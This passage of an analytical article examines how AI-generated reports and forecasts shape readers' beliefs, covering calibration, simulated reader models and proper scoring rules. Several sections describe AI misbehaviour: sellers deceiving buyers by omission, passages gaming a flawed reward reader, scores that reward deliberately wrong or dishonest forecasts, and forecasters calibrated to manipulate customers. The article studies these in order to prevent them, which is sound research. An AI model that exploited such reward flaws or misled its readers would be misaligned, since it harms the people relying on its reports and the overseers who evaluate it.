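Even with the question in view, compressors often failed to pass on the answer. He and colleagues divided their errors into three kinds:

| What was wrong with the summary | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| It contained an incorrect answer | 36.3% |
| It contained no answer | 33.3% |
| It left out part of the answer or necessary details | 30.4% |

In one case, the question was about a patient's heart procedure in May 1995. The record listed it among "other diagnoses", but the summary described a hospital stay in 2020 instead. In another, it was about where a patient's cancer had spread. The summary named only some of the sites and referred to the rest as "multiple metastases", so the answer omitted the lungs, liver, heart and bones. Omissions like these made up almost two thirds of the errors.

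A target can also be too narrow. When the task was to turn a web page into an email, a poem or rap lyrics, summaries written without seeing the task tended to give lower perplexity than summaries written for it. He et al. suggest that the more general summaries preserved features of style and meaning that creative writing needs.

### Equal probabilities, different evidence

Choosing the variable that decides the reader's payoff isn't enough. Suppose a reader is going to bet on the next toss of a coin, so the target variable is how it lands. The machine knows the coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely.

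The correct probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. The report "The chance of heads is 50%" therefore has a divergence of zero, and the machine gains nothing by adding which coin it is. But further evidence should change the reader's belief about the two coins differently.

| | Fair coin | Coin of unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads before any toss | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads after one toss lands heads | 50% | 67% |
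| Chance of heads after ten tosses land heads | 50% | 92% |

Now suppose the reader wins 100 for calling the toss correctly and can first pay 10 for one test toss. The test is useless with the fair coin, but with the other coin the reader can call whichever side came up in the test and be right two thirds of the time. This raises the expected winnings from 50 to 66.7, so the test is worth 16.7, or 6.7 after its cost.

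A reader who knows only that the chance is 50%, and thinks the two kinds of coin are equally common, expects to be right 58.3% of the time after a test. The test seems worth only 8.3 to this reader, which is less than it costs, so the reader never tests and has a regret of 6.7 whenever the coin's bias is unknown. If the test cost 5 instead, the reader would always test, and would waste 5 whenever the coin was fair.

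This is consistent with the square-root bound, which guarantees zero regret when the divergence is zero. The bound applies to decisions whose payoffs depend only on the target variable. The value of testing also depends on how the test result is related to the next toss, and that relationship is outside the target.

Reports about machines can hide the same difference. Suppose one pump has failed once in 100 runs and another has failed 100 times in 10,000. A report that gives both a 1% chance of failure may be correct, but one more failure on the next run would raise the estimate to about 2% for the first pump and only 1.01% for the second. If the operator should replace a pump when its chance of failure exceeds 1.5%, one more run might change the decision about the first pump but not the second.

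The developer could include the test toss in the target, so that the score covers beliefs about two tosses instead of one. Two fair tosses match half the time, while two tosses of the coin with unknown bias match two thirds of the time. If both kinds of coin are equally common, omitting the kind of coin now adds 0.014 nats to the average divergence. This penalty is small. Omitting an unrelated fact with even odds would add 48 times as much if that fact were also in the target. The penalty grows as the target includes more tosses, approaching 0.69 nats for a very long series, but the developer then has to guess which tests the reader might run, and how many.

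## Whose beliefs are measured during training?

After choosing a target variable, a developer needs a reader whose beliefs about it can be scored. Training uses tens of thousands of reports, too many to show to people, so the beliefs usually come from a reader model, a program that reads each report and returns probabilities. The choice of reader model doesn't affect the information loss, which is defined for an ideal reader. But the misreading loss is accurate only to the extent that the reader model interprets reports as people do. If the model correctly interprets a report that people misread, training records no misreading loss.

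### Interpreting silence

By Bayes' rule, a reader's posterior for state t after report m is proportional to

q(t) π̂(m | t).

Here q(t) is the reader's prior, and π̂(m | t) is how often the reader thinks the machine sends m when the state is t. The ideal reader is correct about both. A naive reader draws no conclusion from silence, which amounts to treating silence as equally likely whether the omitted fact is true or false. A strategic reader asks why the machine left something out.

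In the two-part example, the reporter inspected both parts and named only sound ones, so a strategic reader could be certain that an unnamed part was faulty. Suppose instead that the reporter inspects a random selection of parts and still names the ones it finds sound. One part in five is faulty. If the reporter inspects half the parts, the unnamed parts are all the faulty ones (20% of parts) and the sound ones it skipped (40%), so a third of the unnamed parts are faulty. The table gives the misreading loss per unnamed part, in nats.

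| Parts the reporter inspects | Correct chance of a fault after silence | Naive reader | Reader who assumes that it inspects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 1.61 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 71% | 0.62 | 0 |
| half | 33% | 0.05 | 0.31 |

When the reporter inspects only half the parts, the suspicious reader does worse than the naive one. A reader who assumed that the reporter inspected every part would be certain of a fault whenever the reporter was silent, and would have an infinite loss. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026), a paper in economic theory, studies a receiver with the same problem, who sees only the evidence a sender chooses to disclose and doesn't know how much the sender had.

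When the training objective uses a strategic reader, it gives silence about a fault the same score as a warning, as long as the reader has learned what the silence means. Reader models that learn alongside the reporter, like the reconstructors of natural language autoencoders, learn this automatically. This is a reason to train with a naive reader if the report has room to state the condition of every inspected part and say which parts the reporter skipped. Such a report serves both naive and strategic readers.

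Even a plain number can inform one reader and mislead another. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to advise a receiver who wanted to choose an action as close to it as possible. The adviser's payoff was highest when the action exceeded the number by b. In the classical theory of such games, exact numbers aren't credible because the adviser would gain by exaggerating them. With b = 0.12, an adviser can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.26.

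The models used a simpler strategy of announcing the number plus b. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of their messages were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who has seen enough past messages can subtract b, but one who takes the messages at face value is wrong by b nearly every time. At b = 0.12, a receiver fitted to the messages recovered about 82% of the information in the number, compared with 18% in the theory's most informative outcome. These figures exclude one of the eight models, which often did not follow the required format.

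The same study shows how badly a reader model can fail. In some runs the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory allows, and the models replied with a mix of single numbers, ranges such as 0.51 to 0.74, and labels such as "Interval 7". The program that played the receiver took the first number in each message, so it read "Interval 7" as the value 7. GPT-5.5 stated the theory's seven intervals exactly in 80% of its messages at b = 0.01, but the program scored them at only 17% of the possible information. A corrected program scored them at 54%. The error reversed the study's main result, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues caught it only by comparing the text of each message with the correct intervals. If the faulty program had supplied a training reward, it would have penalized some of the clearest reports.

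### Training on a simulated reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues represent the reader in their 2024 method by a reader function f, which takes a question x and a passage z and returns a probability for each possible answer. The reward is

ln f(x, z)_y,

where y is the correct answer. A passage is calibrated only with respect to a particular f, so the same text can be well calibrated for one reader and badly for another.

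They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, in two steps. The first step taught it to express doubt. Before this training, Llama wrote eight paragraphs on the topic of each of 10,000 trivia questions. The larger model Claude 2 merged each set of eight into one summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If nearly all the paragraphs named the same band, the summary gave that band a high probability. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly.

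The second step was reinforcement learning on 40,000 more questions. Having Claude read every passage would have been slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate its readings. One listed the answers in a passage, and the other gave each answer a probability.

Because this substitute reader judged each answer separately, its probabilities could add up to more than 1. A passage that persuaded it to give three rival answers 100% each would have earned a perfect reward whenever any of them was right. The researchers therefore subtracted

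λ |1 − S|,

where S is the sum of the probabilities. They prove that for any λ above 1, the reward is highest only when the reader's forecast equals the true distribution. Inflating every probability by a factor S gains ln S and costs λ(S − 1), which is always more. They used λ = 5, so the passage with three certain answers would lose 10. They also treated any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which limits the loss for omitting the right answer to 9.2 nats instead of infinity.

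The comparison model started from the same point but was rewarded only for stating correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across forecasts grouped by confidence. A value of 0.11 means readers' confidence differed from their accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

| Test | Reader | Rewarded for correct answers: accuracy, calibration error | Rewarded for readers' forecasts: accuracy, calibration error |
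|---|---|---|---|
| trivia | simulated | 63.3%, 0.37 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| trivia | human | 59.6%, 0.40 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| science exams | simulated | 56.1%, 0.44 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| biomedical questions | simulated | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| claims in biographies | simulated | 39.9%, 0.60 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The comparison model never expressed doubt, so the simulated evaluation assigned it a confidence of 100%, which made its calibration error equal to its error rate. Human readers treated it almost identically. Much of the improvement therefore came from expressing doubt at all. The first training step alone reduced calibration error on trivia to 0.17 with the simulated reader and 0.16 with people, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.11 and 0.12.

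Simulated and human readers agreed closely, which is good evidence that reward from simulated readers can carry over to people. But the test was easy for the simulated readers, because most of the confidence statements were percentages and both kinds of reader were instructed to ignore what they already knew. People at work have their own priors and often read vaguer language.

A low calibration error also doesn't show that a passage is informative. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that even a constant forecast can have an error of zero. Band and colleagues checked that their readers' confidence varied widely and tracked accuracy at each level. They did not report log loss, which would also have reflected how informative the passages were, because some readers gave the right answer zero probability, which would have made the average infinite.

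### A naive listener in conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues applied the same idea to conversations, in which several messages shape what the listener believes. In one task, a language model tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house is described by five yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has a garage or is on a quiet street. Another model plays the buyer and is not told to suspect deception. In the underlying theory, this listener assumes that any stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε, for small ε, and learns nothing from omissions.

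Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(1/n) [Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(after)| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ(before)|],

where φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false, bᵢ is the listener's belief about it, and n is the number of messages the speaker sent. It is positive if the conversation has moved the listener away from the truth. Because of the division by n, the same false beliefs count half as much if the seller takes twice as many messages to produce them.

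The score gives each fact the same weight. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the facts as things the listener cares about, and their simulated buyers have preferences covering all 32 combinations of the five features, but the formula doesn't use those preferences. If a buyer needs a garage and doesn't care about a basement, a false belief about the basement adds as much to the score as a false belief about the garage.

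Of the five measures compared, belief misalignment correlated most strongly with people's ratings of deception, at 0.79. The total amount by which the listener's beliefs moved, in any direction, correlated at 0.74, even though that measure doesn't depend on what is true. The share of messages that a judge model labeled deceptive correlated at 0.67, and the judge's ratings on a five-point scale at 0.58. With only 60 conversations, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 is weak evidence that comparing beliefs with the facts improves the measure.

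One of the paper's examples raises doubts about the simulated listener. A charity worker tells a donor about a planned community kitchen at length and avoids the charity's weaknesses, and the conversation gets a high misalignment score of 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues explain that the donor was misled into believing that the charity had already helped 100 children, but their list of beliefs shows that the donor thought so before the first message. The score rose because the donor came to believe, also falsely, that the charity had high administrative costs and that the kitchen was not its next project. The worker had discussed the kitchen in most of the messages and had never suggested that costs were high. The score therefore came from the simulated listener losing track of the conversation, not from deception by omission.

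Training used the house task and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 9,700 pairs of dialogues. Reinforcement learning rewarded the seller for low misalignment over the whole conversation. Both columns in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
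| Gemma 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| imitation of a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| reinforcement learning on misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6% reduction that Abdulhai and colleagues report. This is a large effect, and asking a model to be truthful did not match it. However, task success fell by a quarter, which is more than they suggest by calling the sacrifice insignificant, and imitation achieved much of the reduction with almost no loss of task success.

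The percentage itself means little, because a score of zero on this scale doesn't mean there was no deception. Before rescaling, scores on the house task ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before would score 0.67. In that case, the instruction-tuned seller, which scored 0.49, already left buyers somewhat better informed on average.

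The facts in these tasks are also independent of one another, so hearing more true statements can only make a naive listener's beliefs more accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues chose this deliberately. They explain that if facts were related, a seller who truthfully mentions many bathrooms might lead the buyer to expect many bedrooms, which the house doesn't have. A reader model that treats each fact separately would not register that false belief as harm.

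### Do simulated readers understand words as people do?

Band and colleagues' model mostly wrote percentages. If a report says "possible" or "unlikely" instead, the reader model has to translate the word into a probability, and the machine being trained will learn to use words in whatever sense the reader model gives them.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares the numbers 19 language models gave for 11 expressions of probability with the combined results of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They put most of the others somewhat higher than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%.

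The average for people hides a split between those who take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and those who take it to mean a chance close to a half. Suppose a machine trained with a simulated reader learns to write "it is possible that the valve has stuck" when the correct probability is 51%. The simulated reader assigns 51% after reading this, so its divergence is zero. The divergence is only 0.04 nats for a person who takes the sentence to mean 37%, but 0.86 nats for one who takes it to mean 5%.

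The meaning of such words depends on the event, so no fixed dictionary would solve this. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people interpret the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or, among equally common events, when the consequences are more severe. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which language models interpreted a speaker's words as expressing a higher probability if the models themselves believed the statement. People do this too, but much less. A reader model with this bias would be hardest to convince of things it doesn't already believe.

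When models write such words, they don't use them quite as people do either. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the usual human meanings of 115 expressions and used them to predict whether language models' answers were correct. The predictions were better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. In the eighth, GPT-4o solving school mathematics problems, they were worse than chance, so more confident wording tended to accompany wrong answers.

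Duan and colleagues then fitted a new value to each expression by minimizing log loss on whether the answers were right, and these values predicted correctness considerably better. A reader who uses them is a strategic reader who knows one writer's habits. Such a reader is useful for software that filters a model's answers, but using it as the reader model in training would hide the problem, because people who read the answers don't have the fitted values.

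A model's answers also may not reflect the information in its internal activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six language models could tell if German texts were written by a person or an AI, and compared their answers with those of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. In a pilot test, one commercial model recognized at most 7% of the messages it had written, and another at most 14%.

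In a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, probes could again recover the right answer almost perfectly from every model's activations. Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant) corrected this. In the authorship task, however, post-training made answers less accurate on average. So there is no general rule for whether a base model or its post-trained version answers more faithfully, and a developer who measures a reader's beliefs by asking for them may get a less accurate probability than the reader's activations would support.

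Laubrock also told the models how common AI texts were. When the stated base rate changed, base models adjusted their log-odds too little, and most post-trained models adjusted them too much. Reports about rare faults depend heavily on this adjustment. If a hot pipe means a 60% chance of a stuck valve with a 5% prior, it should mean an 88% chance at a plant where 20% of such valves stick. A reader who adjusts the log-odds by half the right amount would arrive at 77%, and one who adjusts them by 1.5 times the right amount would arrive at 94%.

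### When the machine is wrong

All of this concerns how closely the reader's beliefs match the machine's probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, a reader who matches them perfectly will be wrong in the same way.

Training can itself introduce such errors. Rare outcomes are hard to observe in sufficient numbers, so developers often ask a judge which of two described outcomes is closer to what happened, and train the model to agree. The standard method, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that description i beats description j with probability

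p(i) / [p(i) + p(j)].

If the model uses its probabilities for p, the method goes wrong even when the judge is always truthful. Suppose a valve is closed half the time, fully open half the time, and never half open. The judge prefers whichever description is nearer to the true position, so "half open" beats "closed" when the valve is fully open and loses to it when the valve is closed. In each of the three possible pairs, each description wins half the time, so the method's best fit gives all three positions a probability of one third. A reader who adopts these probabilities has an expected log loss 0.41 nats higher than a reader with the correct ones.

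In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a simulation of a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it should not touch. They calculated the true probabilities of 12 outcomes by running each push with 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. They then gave different kinds of further training to a small language model that had already learned these probabilities well.

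| Further training | Probability given to outcomes that never occurred | Divergence from the true probabilities (nats) | Pushes wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.8% | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| comparisons, Bradley–Terry method | 39–43% | 0.43–0.48 | 13% |
| the same comparisons, using the judge's rule | 0.5–0.6% | 0.03 | 1.5–1.7% |
| actual outcomes | 0.4% | 0.02 | 2.0% |

More comparisons didn't help, because the model was moving towards the method's optimum, which Shi and colleagues had calculated in advance. The same comparisons were enough for another method to learn without the distortion, because it used the judge's rule to calculate how likely each verdict was. Developers rarely know that rule when the judge is human.

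How much the misplaced probability harmed decisions depended on which outcomes received it. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible and counted as hazards, so the model overestimated danger and refused safe pushes. Without those four, about 29 percentage points of misplaced probability remained, but decisions were less than one point worse on average. When the researchers made an accident nine times as bad as a success was good, the distorted model sometimes did better than the accurate one, because its overestimates of danger acted as a safety margin. The experiment used only one small model and one task, but it shows that an accurate model can become inaccurate while learning from truthful feedback.

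Scoring against outcomes corrects such errors, provided that the score is proper. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained language models to give an answer together with a confidence q, for a reward of

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its real confidence.

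Log loss, the obvious alternative, would fail here. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, its penalty has no limit, so a model could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. That earns zero, while an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a log loss of 0.69, or −0.19. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less than a deliberately wrong one. Band and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it depends on the probability the reader gives to the right answer, whichever answer the passage favours.

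Evidence that outcome scores improve forecasts of real events is promising but incomplete. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, after training on a proper score, matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The survey recommends comparing such training with a simple correction of the finished model's probabilities, using the same data and computing power. Otherwise, researchers may credit the training with fixing a distortion that an adjustment requiring much less computation would have removed.

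However, outcomes can't correct the reader model. If the valve has stuck in 51% of the cases where the machine writes "possible", and the simulated reader takes "possible" to mean a 51% chance, every additional outcome will confirm that the report is well written. Only a test with people would show that many of them take the word to mean something else.

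## Can the gaps be narrowed without learning the reader's goals?

Some repairs need almost no information about readers, but they mainly make forecasts safe to believe and do little to make them informative. To recover an important fact that a short report omits, a developer usually needs to know something about what readers might do, how much they have at stake or what they would ask.

### Forecasts that are safe for any reader

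A reader can be worse off believing a forecast than ignoring it, even if the forecast scores better than a useless one. Kleinberg and colleagues construct such a case for squared error, and the same can happen with log loss. Suppose a relief valve sticks half the time, and its controller always reports either a 5% or a 95% probability that the valve is stuck. The valve is actually stuck in 20% of the cases where the controller reports 5%, and in 80% of those where it reports 95%. The average log loss is 0.64 nats, lower than the 0.69 nats from reporting 50% every time.

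Shutting the backup valve incurs a loss of 10, and the operator should do it whenever the chance of a stuck valve is above 10%. If the report is always 50%, the operator shuts the valve every time. When told 5%, the operator leaves it open and has an expected loss of 20, which raises the average loss from 10 to 15. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under every bounded proper score, a forecaster can score as well as one who always reports the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) and still leave some reader much worse off.

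"U-Calibration: Forecasting for an Unknown Agent" proposes measuring forecasts by their U-calibration error, the largest total regret that any reader with utilities between −1 and 1 could have from believing the forecasts, compared with hearing the base rate every time. Any bounded proper score for a yes-or-no question is a weighted mix of single-threshold scores, so checking every threshold gives this error to within a factor of two.

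Their forecasting algorithm keeps the expected error over n forecasts to a constant multiple of √n, whatever the sequence of events, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) improved on this for readers with smooth losses, such as squared error. Its algorithm keeps their regret to a constant multiple of ln n, while every other reader's regret still grows at roughly √n. Over 10,000 forecasts, √n is 100 and ln n is about 9.

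Probabilities can be wrong even when their U-calibration error is zero. Suppose the controller announces 25% when the valve is certainly closed and 75% when it is certainly stuck. Our operator shuts the backup valve every time, just as with a constant 50%, so believing the forecasts causes no regret by this measure. But someone who knew that the valve is never stuck when the controller announces 25% would avoid half of those interruptions.

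*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) proposes a stricter measure that counts this loss, called Calibration Decision Loss. It is the most that any reader with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain, on average, if each forecast were replaced by how often the event happened when that forecast was given. This is the worst regret that misreading can cause. By the square-root bound, it is at most √(2D) on a yes-or-no question with a misreading loss of D nats.

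Ordinary calibration error can exaggerate this regret. In Hu and Wu's example, events forecast at 40% happen 20% of the time, and events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time. The calibration error is 0.2, but a person who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing by trusting the forecasts. Their algorithm reduces the Calibration Decision Loss at a rate of (ln n)/√n for any sequence of events, which is faster than any algorithm can guarantee for ordinary calibration error.

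Both measures protect all readers with bounded payoffs, so they require almost no information about goals. Decision calibration requires less accuracy but more information about goals. Forecasts must be right on average over the occasions when they lead a given reader to a given action. Suppose a forecaster announces 10% and 30% equally often, and the event follows 20% of the time after each forecast. A reader with an action threshold of 50% never acts, and the condition holds because the average forecast is correct. It fails for a reader with a threshold of 25%, who acts on every forecast of 30%.

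A reader whose forecasts meet this condition has no swap regret, meaning they could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another. Full calibration is difficult when the target contains many quantities, because the number of possible forecasts grows exponentially, and decision calibration avoids that difficulty. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach without requiring any reader's utilities. With two quantities, its fast algorithm keeps the swap regret of every reader with k actions to roughly √(kn). For more than two quantities, the paper proves a similar result with a much slower algorithm, which must be given the largest number of actions any reader has. This is a weak assumption, since a developer may know how many buttons an operator has without knowing the operator's utilities.

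### Testing and honesty

A developer also has to check that a finished machine meets the guarantee. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Calibration Decision Loss cannot be estimated from a finite sample. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster announces probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in the sample are the same, so with hindsight one could replace each with the actual outcome. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 for any sample size, although the true loss is zero.

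The proposed solution is for readers to round the forecasts before acting, which lets a tester pool similar forecasts and estimate the loss. The problem is worse for written reports, because a machine may never write the same paragraph twice. A tester would have to group reports by the probabilities readers take from them.

Training on these measures can also reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster has announced 50% ten times and the event has happened three times. The forecaster then learns that the next four events are certain. Announcing 50% for each of them brings the record to seven events in 14 forecasts, which is perfect calibration. Announcing 100% would be honest, but the earlier 50% forecasts would stay miscalibrated, with three events in ten. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, explain that most calibration measures reward misstatements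 by a forecaster who knows the future, and that U-calibration can reward exaggerated uncertainty.

They prove that some conflict is unavoidable for any measure that limits every reader's regret and gives a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coin tosses. Their alternative adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a threshold, takes the total at the worst threshold, and averages it over random subsets of the forecasts. If the true probabilities contain a little random variation, honest forecasting is close to optimal under this measure. Log loss avoids the problem altogether because it scores each forecast separately. In the example, four honest forecasts of 100% have no log loss, while four forecasts of 50% have a loss of 0.69 nats each.

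### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose the relief valve sticks 5% of the time and the sensors always show whether it has. A controller that ignores the sensors and always reports 5% is perfectly calibrated and has no misreading loss, like the earlier classifier that gave everyone 50%. Its U-calibration error and Calibration Decision Loss are also zero in the long run, and it is decision-calibrated for every reader. But its information loss is 0.199 nats, the whole entropy of the valve's state. The operator never shuts the backup valve and loses 5 on average, compared with 0.5 for an operator who knows when the valve has stuck.

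The algorithms of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Hu and Wu use only the record of past events, so a weather forecaster could meet either guarantee without checking current conditions.

Omniprediction also requires the forecasts to be informative. The developer lists rules that choose an action from the machine's observations, and the forecasts must let each reader do nearly as well as the best rule on the list. With the earlier figures for hot pipes, the rule "shut the backup valve if the pipe is hot" would give the operator an average loss of 2.6. The constant forecast of 5% leads to a loss of 5, so it fails this requirement if the rule is on the list.

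Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, extend such guarantees to targets with several quantities and to readers who dislike risk. They assume only that a small change in the outcome causes a small change in the loss. In general, the data needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities, but it grows more slowly for some families of losses that economists use.

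The assumption about goals is fairly weak, but the guarantee covers only the rules on the list. It also assumes that the machine can send a forecast for the whole target. That forecast is a single number for one valve, but it may be a thousand numbers for a thousand parts, and the theory does not specify which ones to leave out.

### A forecaster with its own interests

The freedom that calibration leaves a forecaster is a more serious problem if whoever trains the forecaster gains from the reader's decisions. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a forecaster who wants to influence a reader but must keep the calibration error within a fixed limit. In one of their examples, an event has a 30% chance in half the cases and a 90% chance in the other half.

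Suppose these are the chances that a machine will break down, and the forecaster sells repairs. A repair costs the customer 70 and prevents a breakdown that would cost 100, so the customer buys one when the forecast is at least 70%. The seller can choose among these policies:

| Forecasts | Machines repaired | Customer's average cost | Calibration error | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
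| the correct 30% or 90% | 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% for all the 90% machines and half of the 30% machines, otherwise 30% | 75% | 60 | 0 | 0.14 |
| always 70% | 100% | 70 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Without a forecast, the customer would never buy a repair and would pay 60 on average. The second policy therefore sells more repairs and leaves the customer no better off than with no forecast, even though it is perfectly calibrated. If the seller has a calibration budget of 0.10, the third policy makes the customer worse off than with no forecast.

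Feng and Tang find that when the forecaster's payoff depends only on the forecast, the forecaster's best policy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and report accurately in between. A larger budget for miscalibration doesn't always hurt the reader, though. In one of their examples, the reader does better with a slightly miscalibrated forecaster than with a perfectly calibrated one.

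A forecaster doesn't need to know all the probabilities to serve its own interests while keeping its forecasts decision-calibrated. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns how to do this from past data. With a single reader, the forecaster does about as well as one that knows all the probabilities and is limited to the same class of forecasts.

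Unlike calibration alone, a belief-divergence objective penalizes the seller's second policy, because that policy leaves the customer's beliefs further from the correct probabilities. This protects the customer only if the seller trains the forecaster on that objective and doesn't add a reward for sales.

### Guarding against the worst decision

Another approach is to choose the report with the smallest worst-case regret. In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of this regret called deficiency, which extends Blackwell's theorem to reports that are only approximately as good as each other.

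To calculate the deficiency of a report M relative to the full observations X, imagine a reader who sees only M and tries to produce an imitation of X by some fixed rule, possibly using chance. In each state t of the target variable, the imitation has a distribution Kₜ and the real observations have a distribution Pₜ. The deficiency is

δ = min over rules of max over t of TV(Kₜ, Pₜ),

where TV is the total variation distance. The reader can act on the imitation as if it were real, so their regret is at most Rδ, where R is the range of their utilities. This holds for every decision and every prior, and no smaller multiple of R would do.

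The guarantee covers every prior, so it can fail to distinguish between reports. For example, the machine is idle 50% of the time, busy 49% and failing 1%. Any one-bit report has to merge two of these states, and the best imitation is a coin toss between them, so δ is 1/2 for all three possible reports. These frequencies don't affect δ because it also has to allow for other priors, including one under which the machine fails as often as it works.

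A developer who knows the real base rates can use them instead. The reader then guesses the more common of the merged states, and the worst regret is R times the chance of a wrong guess. That chance is 1% for "idle or not" and 49% for "failing or not", so minimising the worst regret now favours "idle or not", as log loss does. But this comparison assumes the same R for every decision, whereas the operator's utilities span 40 and the scheduler's span 2.

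The remaining option is to name the decisions. The table shows how much each reader loses, on average, compared with knowing the machine's state.

| Report | Operator's regret | Scheduler's regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle or not | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 |
| busy or not | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| failing or not | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

"Idle or not" ties for the smallest worst regret and is better for the scheduler. If one unit of the operator's loss matters twice as much as one of the scheduler's, the operator's 0.39 becomes 0.78 and "failing or not" becomes the better choice. The developer therefore has to know both readers' utilities and how to compare them, which is a strong assumption about goals.

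### Giving rare events more weight

KL divergence is equivalent to a population of readers with different action thresholds, and a developer can change that population. If many readers act on small risks, the natural choice is a weight that rises faster than KL divergence's 1/(c(1 − c)) as the threshold c approaches zero. For example, the weight c^(−3/2) gives a divergence of

2(√p − √q)² / √q,

where p is the correct probability and q is the reader's. Under KL divergence, mistaking 1% for 0.1% is as bad as mistaking 50% for 58.3%. Under this measure, the scores are 0.296 and 0.0083, so the error about the rare event counts 35 times as much. A machine with room for only a few levels of risk would use more of them to distinguish small probabilities.

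The reweighted divergence still comes from a proper score, and the developer needs only a rough idea of the readers' thresholds, not their full utilities. But reweighting can't protect every reader, because Kleinberg and colleagues' result about bounded scores holds for any weights.

Changing the weights also doesn't ensure that a short report mentions the right fact. Suppose the developer asks whether the machine is idle, busy or failing, as three separate questions, and scores the reader's beliefs about all three with the same weights. The report "idle or not" then has a smaller total regret than "failing or not" at every threshold, so no choice of weights can reverse the ranking. At the operator's threshold of 2.5%, the totals are 0.010 and 0.025 if each reader's stakes are 1. Readers with low thresholds care about rare failures, but those who ask whether the machine is idle or busy also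 need to avoid false alarms.

To reverse the ranking, the developer has to give the question about failure more weight than the others, about 27 times as much as each of them with log loss. To choose this weight, the developer has to know that failure matters more than idleness, but reweighting by threshold was supposed to make that information about goals unnecessary.

### Mixing in a few likely goals

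A developer who knows some of the decisions that readers may face can reward good decisions and accurate beliefs together. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of artificial agents to maximize

λ_U E[U] − λ_I E[D] − λ_C I(X;M).

U is the task reward, D is the KL divergence of the listener's beliefs from the speaker's, and I(X;M) measures the complexity of the messages. The three λs are the weights.

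In one experiment, the speaker saw a target location on a map and sent one signal to the listener, who had to go there. Agents learned faster and earned more reward when the objective also gave weight to accurate beliefs. Including accurate beliefs in the objective can therefore help even when the developer already knows how to reward the task. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (2022), a workshop paper by the same team, reports that it also helped agents handle harder tasks and unfamiliar inputs.

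In another experiment, the listener had to tell which of two colours the speaker meant. The researchers compared the agents' colour vocabularies with those of 110 human languages, where a lower score meant a closer match. Agents trained on all three terms scored 0.16, compared with 0.42 for those trained only on the task. This suggests that people would find the vocabulary of the agents trained on all three terms more familiar, but no people used it in the experiment.

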